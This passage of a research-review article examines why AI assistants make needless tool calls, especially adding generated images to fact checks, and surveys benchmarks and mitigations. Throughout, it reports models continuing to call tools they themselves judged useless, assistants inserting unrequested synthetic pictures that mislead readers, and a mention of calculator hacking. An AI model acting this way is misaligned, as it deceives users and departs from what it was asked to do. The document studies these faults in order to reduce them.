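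Medium tasks fall in between, where most models sometimes succeed unaided. The researchers ran every task without tools to check the difficulty levels.

Without special instructions, the six models tested often called tools on easy tasks. On 750 of these tasks, Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, made 864 calls, and Llama-3.3-70B, the largest, made 1,482, or about two per task.

Sun and colleagues then tried different prompts. Telling the models to use tools "only if necessary" barely changed anything. Telling them that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly reduced calls everywhere, including where the models needed them. On easy tasks, this saved 0.55 calls per task and lowered accuracy by 6.3 percentage points. On hard tasks, it saved only 0.35 calls per task and lowered accuracy by 11.1 points.

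Asking models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting prevented some unnecessary calls, but it hurt the Llama models' performance. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it wrote that it would call a tool and then failed to produce a valid call.

Discouraging an image generator during fact checks should do much less harm than discouraging a calculator during hard arithmetic. Some arithmetic problems may be impossible without a calculator, but a generated picture almost never helps to establish what happened in a clip. Applying the same instruction to the whole assistant could do harm, though, by also suppressing posters and illustrations that users had asked for.

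### Judging a call useless and making it anyway

Several experiments suggest that a model's internal state does distinguish requests that need a tool from those that don't, but that this distinction has too little influence on the output to prevent needless calls.

Sun and colleagues recorded each model's hidden state, the model's internal numbers after it reads a request and before it starts to reply. They trained a simple classifier on these numbers to predict whether the model would fail the task without a tool. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly between 89% and 96% of the time, depending on the model. It also worked among tasks of the same difficulty level, so it did more than separate easy tasks from hard ones. They then used this signal to steer the models' tool calls.

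In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) defined need separately for each model. They counted a tool as unnecessary if the model answered the question correctly in all ten attempts without it. They then offered four small open models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search engine for 817 factual questions.

Qwen3-8B called the calculator for 45% of the arithmetic problems it could reliably solve alone. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 14%, but it failed to call the calculator for 74% of the problems where it needed help. The four models searched needlessly on 17% to 34% of the factual questions they could reliably answer.

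Cheng and colleagues also trained two classifiers on the model's hidden states, one to detect whether the model needed the tool and another to detect whether it was about to make a call. When the model's action didn't match its need, the first classifier was usually still right about the need. The two signals were almost unrelated at the point where the model produced its next token. This is only indirect evidence of a gap between knowing and doing, because a model doesn't necessarily use a signal that researchers can extract from it.

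In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions using a search tool that the researchers could make fail, so that it returned irrelevant paragraphs. After each search, they copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether the latest result was useful or useless. The original conversation continued without the question.

When the search tool was failing, the models labeled its results useless 97–100% of the time, but most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven models stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one without being forced to. When software forced it to answer, it got 114 right.

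Showing three of the models a running count of useless results did not cause them to stop searching. Without prompting, only Claude Sonnet 5 stopped partly in response to the evidence, and it still often searched until it ran out of attempts.

The researchers found the same pattern when they asked models to verify 292 claims. After five useless results, the models stopped calling tools and answered on at most 3% of claims. Few other experiments on needless tool calls include fact-checking.

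If image calls work the same way, asking an assistant whether a generated picture would help is a poor safeguard, because it could correctly answer no and then generate one. But the comparison is imperfect. A reworded search might succeed, so it can be reasonable to continue after one or two failures, whereas another generated picture is no better as evidence than the first. Zhang and colleagues also studied when models stop using a tool they have already called, while an unrequested image may involve only one call.

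### Descriptions, input fields and list order

Faghih and colleagues found that a few promotional words in a tool's description could greatly increase the tool's use. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, tested newer models with more ordinary changes. They gave GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus sets of tools that did the same job, such as sending an email. The tools differed in only one respect at a time: the server name, the tool name, the description or the input fields.

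To separate the effect of a change from the effect of a tool's position in the list, they modelled the chance of choosing tool $i$ from a set of $m$ tools as

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta x_i + \gamma_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{\beta x_j + \gamma_j}}$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if tool $i$ has the version being tested, such as a fuller description, and 0 if it has the alternative. $\beta$ measures the effect of that version, and $\gamma_i$ measures the effect of being in position $i$. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and tools that report software problems, the $\beta$ for a fuller description was 1.72, so a fuller description multiplied the odds of choosing the tool by $e^{1.72}$, or about 5.6.

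The fuller descriptions also explained the tool's inputs or outputs. Of 30 estimates of their effect, 21 were statistically significant, all of them positive.

Input fields usually mattered even more. When an email tool's recipient field was named "recipient_id" instead of "to", models chose that tool over an otherwise identical one only 1–10% of the time, probably because the name suggests an identification number and the user had given an email address. Naming the field "receiver" made much less difference.

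When two tools for placing orders differed only in name, all five models chose the one listed first at least 92% of the time. But when the user wanted to copy someone in on an email and only one tool could do that, every model chose that tool, even when it was listed second.

A detailed description of an image generator, with clearly labelled fields for style, size and subject, may therefore make the model more likely to call it. But Li and colleagues' experiment has the same limitation as Faghih's. Nearly every trial ended in a call, and the researchers excluded the few that didn't, so the results don't show whether a fuller description would cause needless calls.

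### From information tools to image generators

An assistant with a separate image generator calls it the way it calls any other tool, so the effects of matching input fields, earlier conversation and list order could carry over to image generators, although nobody has measured how strong they would be. These effects apply less clearly to models that produce images natively.

The rate of useless tool calls in Zeng and colleagues' tests is not a good estimate of how often Grok adds images to fact checks. The leading models made such calls about a fifth of the time, but Fontana and colleagues' count of Grok's images in early 2026 implies that at most roughly 13% of its fact checks contained an image.

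An irrelevance test also differs from a fact check because none of the tools it offers is useful. Someone checking a clip usually needs a search, and the assistant may or may not add a picture to it. The closest parallel comes from another team. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models requests that needed particular tools and counted any extra ones they called. Asked for a bank balance, for example, a model might also fetch the transaction history. The models made about 0.7 unnecessary calls per request on average. They made almost none when the request was precise, but when it was vague they called 2.7 times as many tools as necessary. "Is this real?" is a vague request, and people checking a picture often write something like it. However, transaction history is information about the user's account, whereas a generated image of a street adds no information about the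 clip.

A needless image call also has different consequences from a needless search or calculation. A search or calculation returns its result to the model, which can ignore it, and the user may never see it. An generated image goes to the user as part of the answer, so a single needless call can mislead someone even if the written verdict is correct. If the model writes the verdict before generating the image, the image can't affect the text's accuracy, and a test that scores only the text would detect no harm.

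For images, need also has to be defined by the user's request. Sun and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues counted a tool as necessary when the model could not answer reliably without it. That definition makes sense for a calculator or a search engine but not for an image generator. If a model did not know where a fire was, the generator would count as necessary, and a system trained on that definition might call it when the model was least sure of the facts.

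## Tests of whether a model should answer in text or in images

Adding a generated picture to a fact check is a poor choice of format. Since 2023, researchers building systems that can reply in text or pictures have directly tested how these systems choose between the two. Most were more concerned about the opposite mistake, replying in text when someone wants a picture.

### Scoring the form of a reply

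Wang, Zhuang and Wu (2023), in *SwitchGPT*, trained a small language model to label each of its replies as text, image or speech. If the label was "image", other software sent the reply to an image generator as a prompt. They tested the system on 2,400 instructions, 800 for each form. It scored 86.9% for choosing the right form, and GPT-3.5-turbo scored 88.1%.

This score leaves out the instructions that called for text, because text is a language model's default. That makes it much less useful for studying unrequested images. The 800 text instructions came from TruthfulQA and MMLU, two sets of factual questions, and a needless picture in reply to one of them would have been much like one in a fact check. Wang and colleagues noticed a related fault in HuggingGPT, a system in which ChatGPT calls other models. It sometimes produced unneeded outputs, such as an audio clip alongside a picture.

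*DialogGen* (2024), from researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Tencent and Sun Yat-sen University, scores text replies too. Its benchmark has 9,957 conversations of three rounds each. In every round the user sends either text alone or text with an image, and the right reply is either text or an image, which makes four scenarios. For scenario $j$ in round $i$, the switching accuracy is

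$$\text{Acc}_{ij} = \frac{1}{n_{ij}}\sum_{k=1}^{n_{ij}} c_{ij}^{(k)}$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of replies and $c_{ij}^{(k)}$ is 1 if reply $k$ has the right form and 0 if it doesn't. DialogGen begins a reply with a special marker if it is going to draw, and otherwise writes text. When the right reply is text, its error rate is therefore the share of replies in which it drew a picture instead:

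| Version of DialogGen | Text question, round 1 | Text question, round 3 | Question with an image, round 1 | Question with an image, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20.0% | 35.1% | 4.8% | 23.2% |
| B | 14.6% | 6.1% | 2.1% | 9.0% |
| Final | 5.0% | 4.8% | 2.2% | 4.2% |

Version A was trained on single questions and drawing requests, some of them joined at random into longer conversations. It generated images too readily, and the problem got worse as conversations went on. Version B was also trained on realistic conversations that move between text and images, and the final version was also trained on corrections of its own mistakes.

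The final version averaged 97.24% accuracy across all scenarios, but its error rate on third-round questions about an image was 4.2%. That is close to the 5% false-alarm rate in the earlier example, at which 84% of an assistant's pictures were unwanted. The average doesn't show this problem because the benchmark has roughly equal numbers of each scenario.

Switching accuracy also doesn't measure what the reply contains. Qwen-VL, a model with no special training for the task, scored almost 100% on questions that asked about an image and called for a text reply, even though most of its replies were refusals to answer.

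### Retrieving a picture or generating one

A system that shows a picture may also have to choose between finding one and making one. Koh, Fried and Salakhutdinov (2023), in *Generating Images with Multimodal Language Models*, built a system called GILL that decides both whether to show a picture and whether to find or make it. They added tokens that stand for an image to a language model's vocabulary and trained the model to produce them when an image should appear. These tokens followed every caption in the training data, so this part of the training included no text that should go without a picture.

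To teach a model when to retrieve an image and when to generate one, Koh and colleagues started with 1,632 short descriptions. For each, they generated an image with Stable Diffusion and retrieved the closest match from a large collection of captioned web images. Five people then chose the image that better matched the description. Koh and colleagues kept the roughly 900 cases in which at least four of the five agreed, and used 600 of them to train a simple classifier on the language model's hidden states.

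GILL was designed to retrieve an image when the collection had a strong match and to generate one otherwise. That is reasonable for a picture of a raccoon in a spacesuit but wrong for a fact check. If a missile has supposedly hit a busy street and nobody has a photograph of the damage, the missing photograph is a reason to doubt the story, yet GILL's rule would produce a generated one. The annotators judged how well an image matched a description, so a classifier trained on their choices cannot account for whether the description is true.

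### The token that starts an image

Some models that generate images natively produce a special token where other models would make a tool call. When the model produces this token, the software switches from generating text to generating an image. Anyone counting unrequested images in such a model can log the token, even though there is no separate image generator.

If $q_t$ is the probability of the token at step $t$, given that no image has started yet, the chance that a reply of $T$ tokens includes a picture is

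$$1 - \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1 - q_t)$$

If a model had a one in 100,000 chance of adding a picture at each of 400 steps, about 0.4% of its replies would include one. That is more than ten times the real rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4.

The alternative is a manual switch, in which the software starts the picture at a fixed point. *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (Chen, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in BAGEL, an open model that writes and draws. BAGEL normally writes some reasoning about the picture, and the software then starts the drawing. The researchers trained it on 357,300 of its own samples, each containing a prompt, reasoning, the image-start token and an image. Before this training, BAGEL never produced the token when given the same input. Afterwards, it usually did for simple prompts, always straight after its reasoning.

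The learned switch made little difference to the quality of the pictures. On GenEval, a test of whether images contain the right objects, the trained model scored 0.801 with the learned switch and between 0.797 and 0.810 with switches controlled by software. How often the model used the learned switch varied far more:

| Benchmark | Main focus | Prompts for which the model started an image itself |
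|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Short descriptions of objects | 99.8% |
| DPG-Bench | Long, detailed descriptions | 88.2% |
| OneIG-Bench | Mixed, including rendered text and reasoning | 40.7% |
| WISE | World knowledge | 33.2% |

All of these prompts called for a picture. When the model didn't start one, it usually answered or described the prompt in text. It started none for the 225 OneIG-Bench prompts that test knowledge and reasoning. Chen and colleagues note that the token was much rarer on benchmarks whose prompts read as questions or long descriptions.

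The model still answered many questions in text, presumably because of what it had learned earlier, even though the extra training used only examples that ended in a picture. This is mildly reassuring for fact-checking, since people usually phrase a request to verify something as a question. However, the benchmarks differ in subject and length as well as in phrasing, and the figures come from a single trained version of one model. None of the prompts called for text, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate.

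The test would also have missed rare images. The researchers had the model take the most probable token at every step, so a picture appeared only if the image-start token was more probable than any other token. If that token had a 1% probability at the end of the reasoning, it would never appear in this test, but an assistant that samples tokens according to their probabilities would produce it in about one reply in 100.

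### Pictures the model draws for itself

Some models generate images while working on a problem, and the user may never see those images. *Bridging Modal Isolation in Interleaved Thinking* (2026) describes models that alternate between generating text and images, for example on geometry problems, and process each image before continuing. *Efficient Reinforcement for Visual-Textual Thinking with Discrete Diffusion Model* (2026) distinguishes this from using tools to zoom in on or crop an image. Unlike generating a new close-up, cropping a war photograph can help a model read a shop sign without inventing any detail.

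A working picture of this kind counts as an unrequested image only if it appears in the reply. A log of image calls would include it either way, so estimating the unrequested-image rate from such a log would require checking which pictures the user saw. Searching replies for mentions of pictures is not a good substitute. *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space* (2026) describes a model that learned from reasoning with pictures but reasons only in text, and that still writes phrases such as "zoomed-in view" when no such view exists.

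*When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?* (Zhu, Kan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models answer better when they draw pictures while working on a problem. The test used 100 puzzles of each of six kinds, at three levels of difficulty, and software checked the complete solutions. Some models, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as tested, could read images but not draw them. Others, including Google's Nano Banana 2 and eight open models, could do both.

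In one condition, a model redrew the puzzle with a grid and coordinates and then reasoned in text. In another, it drew the new position after every move. These are Nano Banana 2's results on the easy puzzles:

| Puzzle | Reasoning in text only | Drawing a grid first | Drawing every move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 35% | 55% | 10% |
| Pushing boxes (Sokoban) | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| Tracing a path | 25% | 50% | 30% |
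| Matching tiles (Onet) | 35% | 70% | 15% |
| Moving parked vehicles | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Sliding blocks (Klotski) | 10% | 30% | 5% |

The grid helped because it made information already in the puzzle easier to read. When the researchers supplied a correct grid, Nano Banana 2 solved 85% of the easy mazes and 38% of the hard ones, but it solved none of the hard ones without a grid. Most of the open models did badly even with correct grids, which suggests they were worse at reading pictures than at drawing them.

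Some of the apparent benefit of drawing every move came from the test software, which ran each puzzle for exactly the number of moves in the best solution and so revealed part of the answer. When Zhu and colleagues stopped doing this, the open model Show-o2 fell from 56.6% to zero on the easy parking puzzles.

The most relevant result for fact-checking is that an image from the wrong maze lowered accuracy more than random noise did. Qwen3.6-Plus solved 70% of the easy mazes using text alone, 83.3% with a grid drawn by Nano Banana 2, 60% with random noise in place of a helpful drawing, and 15% with an image from a different maze.

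So a plausible picture of the wrong thing did far more harm than a meaningless one. If an assistant generated a picture of a burning street before reaching a verdict on a clip, and then treated the picture as information about the clip, its written answer might suffer in the same way. This is a guess, since a maze is very different from a news photograph, but it is a reason for tests to record whether the picture came before or after the verdict.

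Making text the default is one way to limit the risk. *S1-VL* (2026), a model for scientific problems, reasons in text unless the expected benefit of manipulating the image is high enough.

### Whether any benchmark penalises an unrequested image

Several recent benchmarks can't detect whether a model adds unrequested images because they always require an image. All 1,000 questions in *UEval* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) require both text and images. About half the scoring criteria concern the images, so a correct answer in text alone would lose roughly half the marks. In *IMUG-Bench* (2026), a prompt for generation tasks includes the instruction "generate one image", so the model doesn't have to decide whether to produce one.

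*UEval* shows what can go wrong when a factual answer includes a realistic picture. One question asks why people can stand on the Statue of Liberty. The right picture would show the inside of the crown, but Gemini 2.5 Flash drew a nonexistent external platform above the statue. The user had asked for a realistic image, so this is not an example of an unrequested one, but it would still mislead a reader.

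The closest thing to a penalty comes from Patel, Hupkes and Strader (2026), in *Modality Maturity Index*. Their 893 prompts call for text, images, audio, video or documents, or some combination of these. The right form is meant to be clear even though the prompt may not name it. For each reply they calculate precision (the share of the forms supplied that the prompt called for) and recall (the share of the forms called for that the reply supplied), and combine them:

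$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a question calls only for text and the reply adds a picture. Precision is 1/2 and recall is 1, so the score is 2/3. A reply that leaves out a picture when the user wanted both text and a picture also scores 2/3, although in a fact check the unrequested picture is the worse mistake.

The benchmark's separate quality measure has a larger gap because it averages scores only over the forms the prompt called for. An extra picture doesn't affect the result, whether it is a harmless chart or a fake image of a missile strike.

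In the main test, five models scored between 15.6 and 34.9 out of 100 for supplying the right forms of output, mostly because they replied in text when the prompt called for something else. Three models did much better when Patel and colleagues gave them tools for making images, audio and video, so the low scores partly reflect a lack of tools and don't show that assistants rarely add pictures.

DialogGen's benchmark also penalises models for giving a picture in place of a text answer. But no published benchmark appears to combine fact-checking requests with a penalty for adding a generated picture and a check that the verdict is correct.

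### A proposed matched test

The test described here is a proposal, and the numbers in its examples are invented. It would start with several hundred images, some genuine, some with false captions and some AI-generated. Each would be paired with a verification request and a creative request in similar words. For a photograph of the Glasgow fire, these might be "Is this picture of Glasgow Central real?" and "Can you make this picture of Glasgow Central a watercolour?"

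The assistant would get every request twice, in separate conversations, once with its image generator on and once with it off. The system prompt, the search tool and the saved search results would stay the same.

| Request | Generator on | Generator off |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Is there an unrequested image? Is the verdict correct? | Is the verdict correct? |
| Creative | Did the assistant withhold the image? | Does it say that it can't make one? |

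With the generator on, let $u$ be the share of verification replies that contain an unrequested image, and $w$ the share of creative replies that lack the image the user wanted. An assistant that ignored the request and added pictures to a random share $p$ of its replies would have $u = p$ and $w = 1 - p$. So the quantity

$$1 - u - w$$

is zero for an assistant that can't tell the requests apart and 1 for one that always gets them right. Testers should still publish $u$ and $w$ separately. An assistant with $u$ = 4% and $w$ = 0 gets the same combined score as one with the figures reversed, but only the former puts generated pictures in fact checks.

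For the verdicts, testers would compare answers about the same photograph. Suppose that, out of 500 photographs, 30 verdicts change from right to wrong when the generator is on and 12 change from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by

$$\frac{30 - 12}{500} = 3.6\%$$

with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points either way. This comparison could reveal harm even in replies without pictures, which merely having a tool available seems to have caused in some of the arithmetic tests.

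Software can find the images, but people should judge what a reader would think they are. In Patel and colleagues' experiment, a language model's judgements about images matched those of human annotators only 66.5% of the time. Requests that imply a picture, such as requests for a map, need their own category.

The test would be useful for comparing different assistants, or the same assistant before and after a change. It would not measure how often assistants produce unrequested images in ordinary use, and a test with a few hundred photographs would probably miss a fault as rare as calculator hacking.

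## Restricting the tool and writing rules for refusal

Developers can stop an assistant from generating images without retraining it. They can use action-space restriction, which limits the tools a model can call in a given context, even if it would otherwise call others. They can also leave the tools available and tell the model when to use them. Restriction is more reliable once it applies, but it requires a way to identify which messages it should apply to.

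### Turning the generator off for one reply

Developers send the model a list of tools with each request, so the simplest way to restrict a tool is to leave it off the list. An app can offer search and image generation for one message and search alone for the next, so that the second prompt contains no definition of the image generator.

OpenAI also has a `tool_choice` setting, which can let the model decide whether to call a tool, require a call, force a particular function or, when set to "none", prevent calls. It can also limit the model to a subset of the listed tools. *Class ToolChoiceAllowed*, a reference page for OpenAI's Java library, gives an example subset that includes `image_generation`. For a fact check, a developer could allow web search and leave out `image_generation`.

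The advantage of allowing a subset of the tools, rather than shortening the list, is that OpenAI can reuse its earlier processing of a list that stays the same between requests and charge less. But the model still receives the image generator's definition. Paturi and colleagues found that an unneeded tool can make answers worse even when the model doesn't call it, so blocking the call may not remove every side effect. The model might also promise a picture that it can't generate.

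Anthropic's *Define tools* describes four settings: the model decides whether to call a tool, it must call some tool, it must call a particular tool, or it can't call any. None of them restricts the model to a named subset of tools. Preventing all calls would also turn off web search, which a fact check usually needs, so a developer using Claude would have to remove the image generator from the tool list for that request. According to a more recent version, some models and settings don't support forced calls, but developers can still turn calls off.

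A model that generates images natively may have no separate tool to remove. If the model begins each image with a special token, the software can prevent it from generating images by setting that token's probability to zero.

The restriction has to cover image editing as well. Otherwise an assistant that can't generate an image of a burning street might still add flames to the photograph the user attached.

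### Recognising a fact check

An app that both makes posters and checks facts needs a router, which is software that reads each message and selects the tools before the main model replies. The router will fail to recognize some verification requests, and how much this matters depends on which ones.

Suppose 10,000 verification requests would lead to 100 unrequested images, and the router recognises 95% of the requests. If the requests it misses are typical, about five images remain. But the router and the main model could both misinterpret a message such as "Show me whether this is Tel Aviv". If half of the unrequested images come from messages the router misses, 50 remain. A test of the router should therefore include many requests that have led to unrequested images, since its accuracy on ordinary fact checks could overstate how many of these images it prevents.

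The router can also block pictures people want. Fontana and colleagues found a generated image in about 2.5% of Grok's conversations, or 25,000 in a million. If users wanted nearly all of these images and the router wrongly blocked 2%, about 500 people would not get their picture. If 200,000 of the million conversations were fact checks, and unrequested images were as common in them as calculator hacking was in GPT-5.4, there would be only about 70 unrequested images to prevent. The router could still be worthwhile if the app makes it easy to ask again, for example with a button that turns the generator on.

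Some messages ask for both a fact check and an image. A user might ask whether a team won last night and request a poster if it did. A router that gives each message a single label will mishandle one of the two requests. The app could check the result with the generator off, then turn the generator on for the poster. It also has to decide again for each message, because a user who has just made a birthday card may next ask about a war photograph.

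### Confirmation and a final check

The model could also ask the user before generating an image. In an earlier example, a model made 95 wanted and 495 unwanted images from 10,000 verification requests. With a confirmation step, it would ask 590 questions instead. If everyone who wanted an image agreed, and a tenth of the others agreed without much thought, it would make 95 wanted images and about 50 unwanted ones.

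"Would you like an invented illustration?" is a clearer question than "Would you like to see the damage?", which sounds like an offer of a photograph. The software also has to block the call to the image tool until the user agrees, because the model may skip confirmation if it is only an instruction in the prompt. Another problem on X is that the question and the user's answer would both be public posts.

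Finally, the system can check the finished reply before posting it. This works for both separate generators and native models, and it can take fairly little compute because most replies have no picture. At Grok's rate, software would need to examine only about 25,000 replies in a million, so it could use a slower, more thorough model than the router uses.

A final check adds little if it misses the same requests as the router. Suppose the router misses 5% of verification requests and the check misses 10% of what reaches it. If their errors are unrelated, only 0.5% of verification requests get past both. If the check relies on the same classifier as the router, close to 5% could.

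Deleting the picture may not be enough, because the text might still refer to it ("as the image shows") or include claims about the event that the model based on it. It is safer to discard the whole reply and have the model write another with the image generator off.

### The instructions xAI published for Grok

In May 2025, xAI instructed its chat assistant to ask for confirmation before generating an image but did not give its reply bot on X the same rule. The rule is in the chat assistant's prompt file, `grok3_official0330_p1.j2`. *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版*, a post on the developer site of the Chinese cloud company Volcengine, copies both prompts from xAI's public repository.

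The bot's file, `ask_grok_summarizer.j2`, doesn't mention images. It contains the user's question, an analysis of the post, and instructions for Grok to write a balanced reply of up to 750 characters and to express uncertainty when it is unsure of the answer. People who tagged Grok under war footage were using this bot, so the published confirmation rule did not cover them.

The chat rule was probably in use at the time. Leaked System Prompts' *Grok 3 System Prompt* (2025), an unofficial copy taken from a shared Grok conversation, has the same wording. It is dated May 4, 12 days earlier than Volcengine's copy.

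These files don't show what the bot's instructions were in March 2026, when Tal Hagin asked it about the missile footage. xAI, which now uses the name SpaceXAI on the coding site GitHub, last updated its prompt repository there on November 18, 2025. The bot's file could have changed between May and November, and the company could have changed the deployed bot later without publishing the new text. Published and deployed prompts had differed before. In July 2025 the software developer Simon Willison noticed that a passage xAI had blamed for Grok's antisemitic replies was missing from the history of its published prompts. He suggested updating the repository automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt.

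Another file in the collection, the prompt for Grok's research mode, DeepSearch, has an instruction for one kind of visual that could cause trouble with another. Some DeepSearch tools produce "cards" for the answer, such as ones with financial data. Under this prompt, Grok is supposed to check that cards are relevant, include them as early as possible, and put them where they best support its claims. That is reasonable for a card showing a share price, but if the tools included an image generator, Grok could follow the same instruction and put a synthetic scene beside a claim as though it were evidence. The file leaves the list of tools blank for software to fill in, so it doesn't show whether this could happen.

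### OpenAI's and Anthropic's guidance on unrequested actions

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish general principles for their models. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, its Model Spec covers instructions that leave details open, especially when the model is working as an agent. OpenAI expects the model to fill in the details while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". This guidance fits an agent that might send an email or delete a file better than it fits a picture in a private chat.

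Anthropic's principle is more relevant to this problem. An unofficial copy of *Avoiding harm*, a chapter of Anthropic's guidance for Claude, distinguishes outputs that someone explicitly requested from "uninstructed" ones that rest on Claude's own judgement, and generally holds the latter to a higher standard. It also treats direct harms as worse than harms that occur through another person's free choices. Both distinctions count against a fake photograph in a fact check, because nobody asked for it and the assistant itself misleads the reader. Under Anthropic's official *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Claude should also avoid deceptive actions while being helpful.

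OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. That is a reason to give people the pictures they ask for, even if an assistant might consider them pointless, but not to add pictures they didn't ask for.

OpenAI advises developers to describe in the system prompt when to use each function and when not to. Anthropic's *Claude Cookbook* warns that Claude "can be over-eager to call tools" and likewise recommends a detailed prompt. Developers could use the prompt to instruct a model not to use an image generator to answer questions about whether something happened or whether a picture is authentic.

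### Does telling the model work?

Paturi and colleagues added four sentences to the system prompt explaining that tools are optional and don't limit what the model may answer. Under this instruction, the model should call a tool only when the question requires the information that tool provides, and otherwise answer from its own knowledge. The researchers then repeated their experiment with the same questions and tools.

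| Model | Correct when tool not needed, before → after | Called tool when needed, before → after | Correct when tool needed, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.4% → 64.4% | 85.8% → 90.0% | 78.8% → 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.4% → 93.8% | 99.2% → 97.4% | 98.6% → 94.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6% → 93.4% | 98.2% → 98.6% | 95.4% → 86.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 94.6% → 95.2% | 94.4% → 72.4% | 84.6% → 79.8% |
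| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100.0% → 97.6% | 99.6% → 89.8% | 86.0% → 85.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.0% → 83.6% | 100.0% → 99.6% | 35.0% → 87.2% |

On questions that didn't need the tool, average accuracy rose from 63.5% to 88.0%. Llama gained the most, 45.6 percentage points. GPT-OSS 20B gained almost nothing and stopped making many of the calls it needed. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8.6 points on questions that needed the tool even though it called the tool slightly more often, so missed calls can't explain the drop.

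Paturi and colleagues did not report how many needless calls remained after they added the instruction. Their results therefore support using such an instruction to protect the written verdict, but they don't show that it would prevent unrequested images. The effect also varied so much between models that a developer would need to test the exact wording on each new model.

Stronger discouragement suppressed useful calls in Sun and colleagues' tests. They compared their prompts with a method that uses the model's internal signal of whether it needs a tool. These are average changes across six open models, relative to a neutral prompt:

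| Method | Change in calls per task | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| "Only if necessary" | −0.06 | −1.0 |
| "Expensive, use sparingly" | −0.46 | −8.4 |
| "Do not use any tools" | −0.71 | −28.7 |
| Internal signal | −0.48 | −1.7 |

The internal-signal method, called Probe&Prefill, uses the classifier that Sun and colleagues trained on the models' hidden states. Before each reply, the classifier estimates the probability $p$ that the task needs a tool. If $p$ is below a threshold $\tau$, software begins the reply with the words "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, the software begins it with a sentence saying that the model needs a tool. The model then continues the reply and can still do the opposite.

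This reduced calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The other method with a similar loss in accuracy reduced calls by only 4.2%. The classifier runs in less than a millisecond. The opening sentence was only partly effective on the Llama models, but the method worked on them when the software forced the reply to begin in the format of either a direct answer or a tool call. On Search-o1, a test with real web searches, Sun and colleagues reduced search calls by up to 56% without losing accuracy.

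Adapting the method to images would require new training labels for whether the user wanted a picture. The paired requests from the matched test proposed earlier could provide the examples. Only the companies could do this for ChatGPT or Grok, because outsiders can't access those models' hidden states.

A 38% reduction would also be disappointing for unrequested images, since 62% of them would remain. But that figure comes from tasks in which some tool calls were useful. For fact checks, a developer could set a much stricter threshold with little loss. The classifier could also control the tool list directly, so the model couldn't override its decision.

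### One rule, five requests

A rule for fact checks has to cover requested images as well as unrequested ones. It could say that when someone is trying to find out what happened, the assistant won't generate anything a reader could mistake for a record of the event, even on request. The assistant could still show existing photographs, maps and charts. Such a rule would be a form of context-sensitive refusal, in which an assistant declines to generate in one setting what it would generate in another.

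| Request | Answer in a fact check | When generating would be fine |
|---|---|---|
| "Is this photo real?" | Text, with links to earlier copies of the photo | The question never calls for a new picture |
| "Map where this happened" | A real map, marked with a sourced location | A map of an imaginary country |
| "Chart these figures" | A chart drawn by code, with its source | Decoration around a chart for a poster |
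| "Show what the strike looked like" | Sourced photographs, or a statement that none are available | A storyboard for a film |
| "Sharpen this suspect's face" | An enlarged crop, with an explanation of its limits | Retouching a family portrait |

The first request is the simplest, since the assistant can always answer in words. For the second, it has to establish the location before drawing anything. If the clip of the Glasgow fire comes with a claim that it shows Tel Aviv, a map of Tel Aviv would repeat the false claim. If nobody has confirmed the location, a precise map pin would suggest more certainty than there is.

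Code is better than an image generator for the chart because it calculates the height of each bar from the numbers, and the reader can check the bars against them. The numbers may still be wrong, and a neat chart could make invented casualty figures look official, so the chart needs to include their source.

"Show what the strike looked like" is harder because the user has asked for a picture, so a generated image would not be unrequested. But "show" may well mean "find me photographs". The request also presupposes that there was a strike, which may itself be in doubt. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that an August update to the Model Spec clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. The assistant should first say whether reliable sources confirm the strike. If they do but there are no photographs, it can describe the reported damage in words.

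A user who says they want an image of the scene for a novel should normally get it, even if the conversation began with a fact check. Someone could lie about the novel to get a convincing fake. They would know the picture was synthetic, but others might not, especially if the reply is public. The rule mainly protects people who ask in good faith, so a company would still need separate limits on deliberate fakes.

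Using an image generator to sharpen the suspect's face poses the greatest risk to somebody outside the conversation, because the result might resemble an innocent person. Suppose the face is 16 by 16 pixels and the user wants it at 256 by 256. Each original pixel becomes a block of 256. If the original pixel is the average of its block, it fixes one value, and the generator has to supply the other 255. Many different faces would fit the same blurred image. Enlarging the original pixels or adjusting the brightness doesn't invent features. The same OpenAI update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", and this user needs the answer to be clear about what the tool can't recover.

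### Keeping useful diagrams

Turning off the image generator for fact checks is much narrower than banning all pictures, which would also remove maps and charts that help readers. The Grok 3 chat prompt already lists a canvas panel for basic charts separately from image generation. A developer could turn off the generator and leave on the canvas, a mapping service and the image search.

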